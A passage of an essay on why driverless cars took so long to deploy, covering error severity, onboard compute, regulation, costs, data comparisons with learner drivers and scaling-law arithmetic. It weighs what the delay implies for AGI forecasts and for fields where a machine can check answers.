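His diagnosis has proved more accurate than his warning about expansion. Waymo's cars still had trouble with crowds and closed lanes in 2026, yet the company had expanded to 15 cities while its crash rate stayed far below that of human drivers. The company didn't need a general solution to edge cases to drive more safely than the average person on the streets it used, so edge cases alone cannot explain why the service took so long to spread.

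The most important other factor in the long development time is how much harm an error can do. Unfamiliar situations produce failures, and the severity of a failure determines how rare it has to be before a company can sell the product. People will buy a robot vacuum cleaner even if it gets stuck every week. If each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes two years, a product that people will accept at 99% reliability goes on sale eight years before one that needs 99.9999%, even if both generalise equally well. A long delay therefore partly reflects how reliable the product had to be.

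Limited computing power in the car may also have slowed development. A Tesla computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 32 billion model parameters at four bits each, whereas a language model can run on many processors in a data centre. Yarrow Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, calls this the most plausible objection to the argument from driving and credits it to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Bouchard also asks why Tesla doesn't test this by filling the trunk of a car with processors. That would be a good experiment, but no company appears to have published one. Better sensors would probably have helped less, because in most of the failures investigated in detail, the car had detected something in its way.

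Regulation explains some of the delay, for example in Tokyo, where the law still requires a person in the driver's seat. In the United States, Christiano judged in 2023 that the rules already allowed deployment and that better technology would speed it up considerably. California's harshest measures, the suspension of Cruise in 2023 and the freeway ban on Waymo in 2026, both came after failures on the road, so they are not a cause of delay wholly separate from the technology's limits.

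The cost of running driverless cars also helps explain their slow deployment. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had so few cars because they were not yet economical. Waymo had access to far more, since in 2018 it made agreements for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, many times the fleet it had eight years later. The industry also had ample research funding, which Marcus puts at over $100 billion in total. Running the cars took many staff, and the New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for every car. Some of the expense came from the cars' need for help in difficult situations, but even with perfect software, an operator would still have to pay for sensors, maps, depots and charging.

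Finally, the early developers had weaker methods. Google started its project in 2009, three years before AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the time was spent developing basic perception and common sense, which large pretrained models now provide from the start. If so, bringing AI into a new line of work might be like taking a present-day driverless car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

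Karpathy agreed that the newer models are more general, but said they still have many gaps and that nobody knows how much they provide without further work. The driving record supports his caution, because Waymo was already using a vision-language model when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in November 2026. It also partly supports Patel's view, since Waymo's service spread much faster after 2024 than before, though the company also had more money and experience by then.

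Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the delay. Unfamiliar situations probably account for a substantial part of it, both directly and through the costs and restrictions that followed failures. But the same weakness in handling unfamiliar situations might have delayed a product very little if its failures were less serious.

### Twenty hours of practice, or sixteen years?

Comparing driverless cars with learner drivers seems to offer more direct evidence about generalisation. Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while driverless cars have needed vastly more data. The usual reply is that the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience of objects, people and movement, and the practice only adapts it to driving.

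Patel answers that even counting 16 years of experience, people need 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla. The comparison depends heavily on what one counts. At 16 waking hours a day, 16 years is about 93,000 hours.

| Experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 (270 million at 12 mph) | 22.5 million | 1.1 million times | 240 times |
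| Miles in Teslas with supervised self-driving (10 billion at 30 mph) | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |
| Waymo's simulated miles (taking 20 billion at 12 mph) | 1.7 billion | 83 million times | 18,000 times |

Counting a learner's earlier life as experience shrinks each ratio by a factor of nearly 5,000, so that experience explains much of the gap. For Tesla, the remaining gap is about as large as Patel says, but it is smaller for Waymo's driverless miles. All these figures overstate how much driving the software needed, because companies drive many miles to test the cars or carry passengers and do not train on all of them. New drivers also crash far more often than experienced ones, so 20 hours of practice is enough to get a licence but not to reach the average human crash rate.

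Experiments confirm that prior knowledge matters. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that objects no longer looked like what they were. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under two minutes for the original, because they could no longer use what they knew about ladders, keys and monsters.

But nobody has given a general model the equivalent of 18 years of video, reading and virtual worlds, then taught it to drive in 30 hours. Engineers could do this if prior experience fully explained how people learn to drive in that time. Either the learning methods lack something that people have, or a model with that much knowledge is too large and slow to control a car.

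Patel also points out that deaf and blind people receive much less sensory data but are just as intelligent. That is a good reason to doubt that the quantity of sensory data explains human intelligence in general. It is less relevant to driving, which depends directly on years of seeing how things move.

Could larger models close the gap? Patel uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022, in the study known as Chinchilla. If N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, then

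error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget between model size and data in the best way, the size term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term. Its data term could therefore be 1.82 times as large for the same total error, which reduces the data needed by a factor of

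1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size cannot explain a gap of thousands.

That conclusion is less certain for cars, because a model that has to run on a car's computer may be much too small for the amount of data it trains on. If its size term were ten times its data term, removing the size term would reduce the data needed by a factor of 11^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 5,000. The formula describes text rather than driving, and nobody has published these figures for a driverless car. But the calculation shows that a small computer could in principle account for much of the apparent difference between learner drivers and machines.

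### Driving as a lower bound on general intelligence

Brooks took the delay as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board, is very far off. An AGI should be able to drive a car, but a self-driving car does not need general intelligence, so AGI cannot arrive before AI can drive like a person. Urmson had said in 2019 that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to become part of traffic. Brooks considers driving a very low bound for AGI, so he concluded that even the 18 experts surveyed for a book by Martin Ford, whose average forecast for AGI was around 2099, were on the whole wildly optimistic.

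Brooks's argument is sound if AGI includes everything a person can do, but it also depends on a date for Level 5 cars. Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades, so his 30 to 50 years may describe how fast people would replace their cars as much as when the technology would be ready. Brooks replied, correctly, that those early deployments would not be Level 5, and there is still no Level 5 car in 2026. But the date also depends on progress in other AI, because a rapid advance in general models could bring forward the arrival of Level 5.

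Karpathy told Patel that people now usually leave physical work out of the definition of AGI, which he considers a major concession. Under this narrower definition, AGI would be AI that could do any job at a computer, and it might arrive before a car that can drive anywhere.

Bouchard puts the argument in terms of probability. If AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, one would expect the easier problem of driving to have been solved by 2023, and it hadn't been. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30 percent chance before considering cars. They think there would be a 50 percent chance of no Level 5 car by 2023 if AGI were on its way, and 90 percent otherwise. The lack of such a car should reduce their 30 percent to

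(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19 percent.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Bouchard that 12 years is a long time in AI. Twelve years earlier, in December 2011, AlexNet did not exist and simple image classification was still hard. On this view, a world with AGI in 2035 could easily have had no Level 5 car in 2023. Raising the probability of that in the calculation from 50 to 80 percent gives a final figure of 28 percent, so the lack of a Level 5 car hardly changes the estimate.

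Bouchard thought it highly plausible that driving is close to an AGI-level problem, which would also weaken the argument. Christiano also took that possibility seriously, because evolution has made people very good at perceiving and reacting quickly, so tasks that feel easy to us may be harder for a machine than science or engineering. The delay made him somewhat more cautious about AI generally. In 2023 he still gave about a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

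### Where a machine can check the answer

AI has since advanced much faster in some fields than one would expect by analogy with driving. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Both fields let a system fail many times before it succeeds. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of 100, and that a program can check every attempt. In 500 independent attempts, its chance of finding at least one proof is

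1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 percent.

When a system can attempt a task repeatedly and discard its failures, a success rate of 1 percent is enough, because the 99 failures in every 100 attempts use only computing time. A driverless car gets one attempt at each intersection, and even a car that succeeded on 99.9999 percent of miles would fail about once every million miles.

Training is also easier when a program can check the results. According to Patel, developers have a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, use a program to pick out the correct attempts, and train the model on those. The same method can teach a driving model to avoid collisions in a simulator, but not to avoid mistakes that a simple program cannot recognise.

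This undermines the prediction that the rest of AI will have the same delay. When a machine can check the answers and failed attempts do little harm, a system can be very useful without being highly reliable. Vance's own example from customer service also weakens the prediction. Vance estimated that to match the staff at McDonald's, a language model could make a racist or similarly offensive remark no more than about once in 2.5 billion customers. Companies have since released chatbots to the public without showing that they are anywhere near that reliable, because most users put up with occasional bad answers.

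The claim that narrow skill doesn't generalise by itself is easier to defend. AI can clearly succeed at new problems within mathematics, since a proof of an open conjecture cannot have been in the training data. But Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data, often with hundreds of human experts producing examples for a single skill. If that is right, much of the progress came from making new tasks familiar, as Waymo does when it prepares for another city. This can work very well commercially, since a company trains a model once and runs many copies.

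The analogy with driving remains closest for work in which mistakes are harmful and hard to notice or undo. This can include software. Karpathy gave Patel the example of a security flaw that exposes the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. A program with such a flaw may pass all its tests, just as a car may drive well until it meets a flooded road. Patel cited an estimate that a human driver makes a mistake every seven years on average. An AI system that writes code 1,000 times as fast as a person would do seven years' work in less than three days, so even a very low error rate could produce frequent failures.

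In such work, people are likely to stay involved long after AI starts doing most of it. Karpathy expects call centres, for example, to give AI about 80 percent of the volume, while people handle the rest and supervise. Driving followed a similar path. Drivers were using lane-keeping and automatic braking years before anyone could hail a driverless car, and robotaxis still depend on remote staff in some of the hardest situations.
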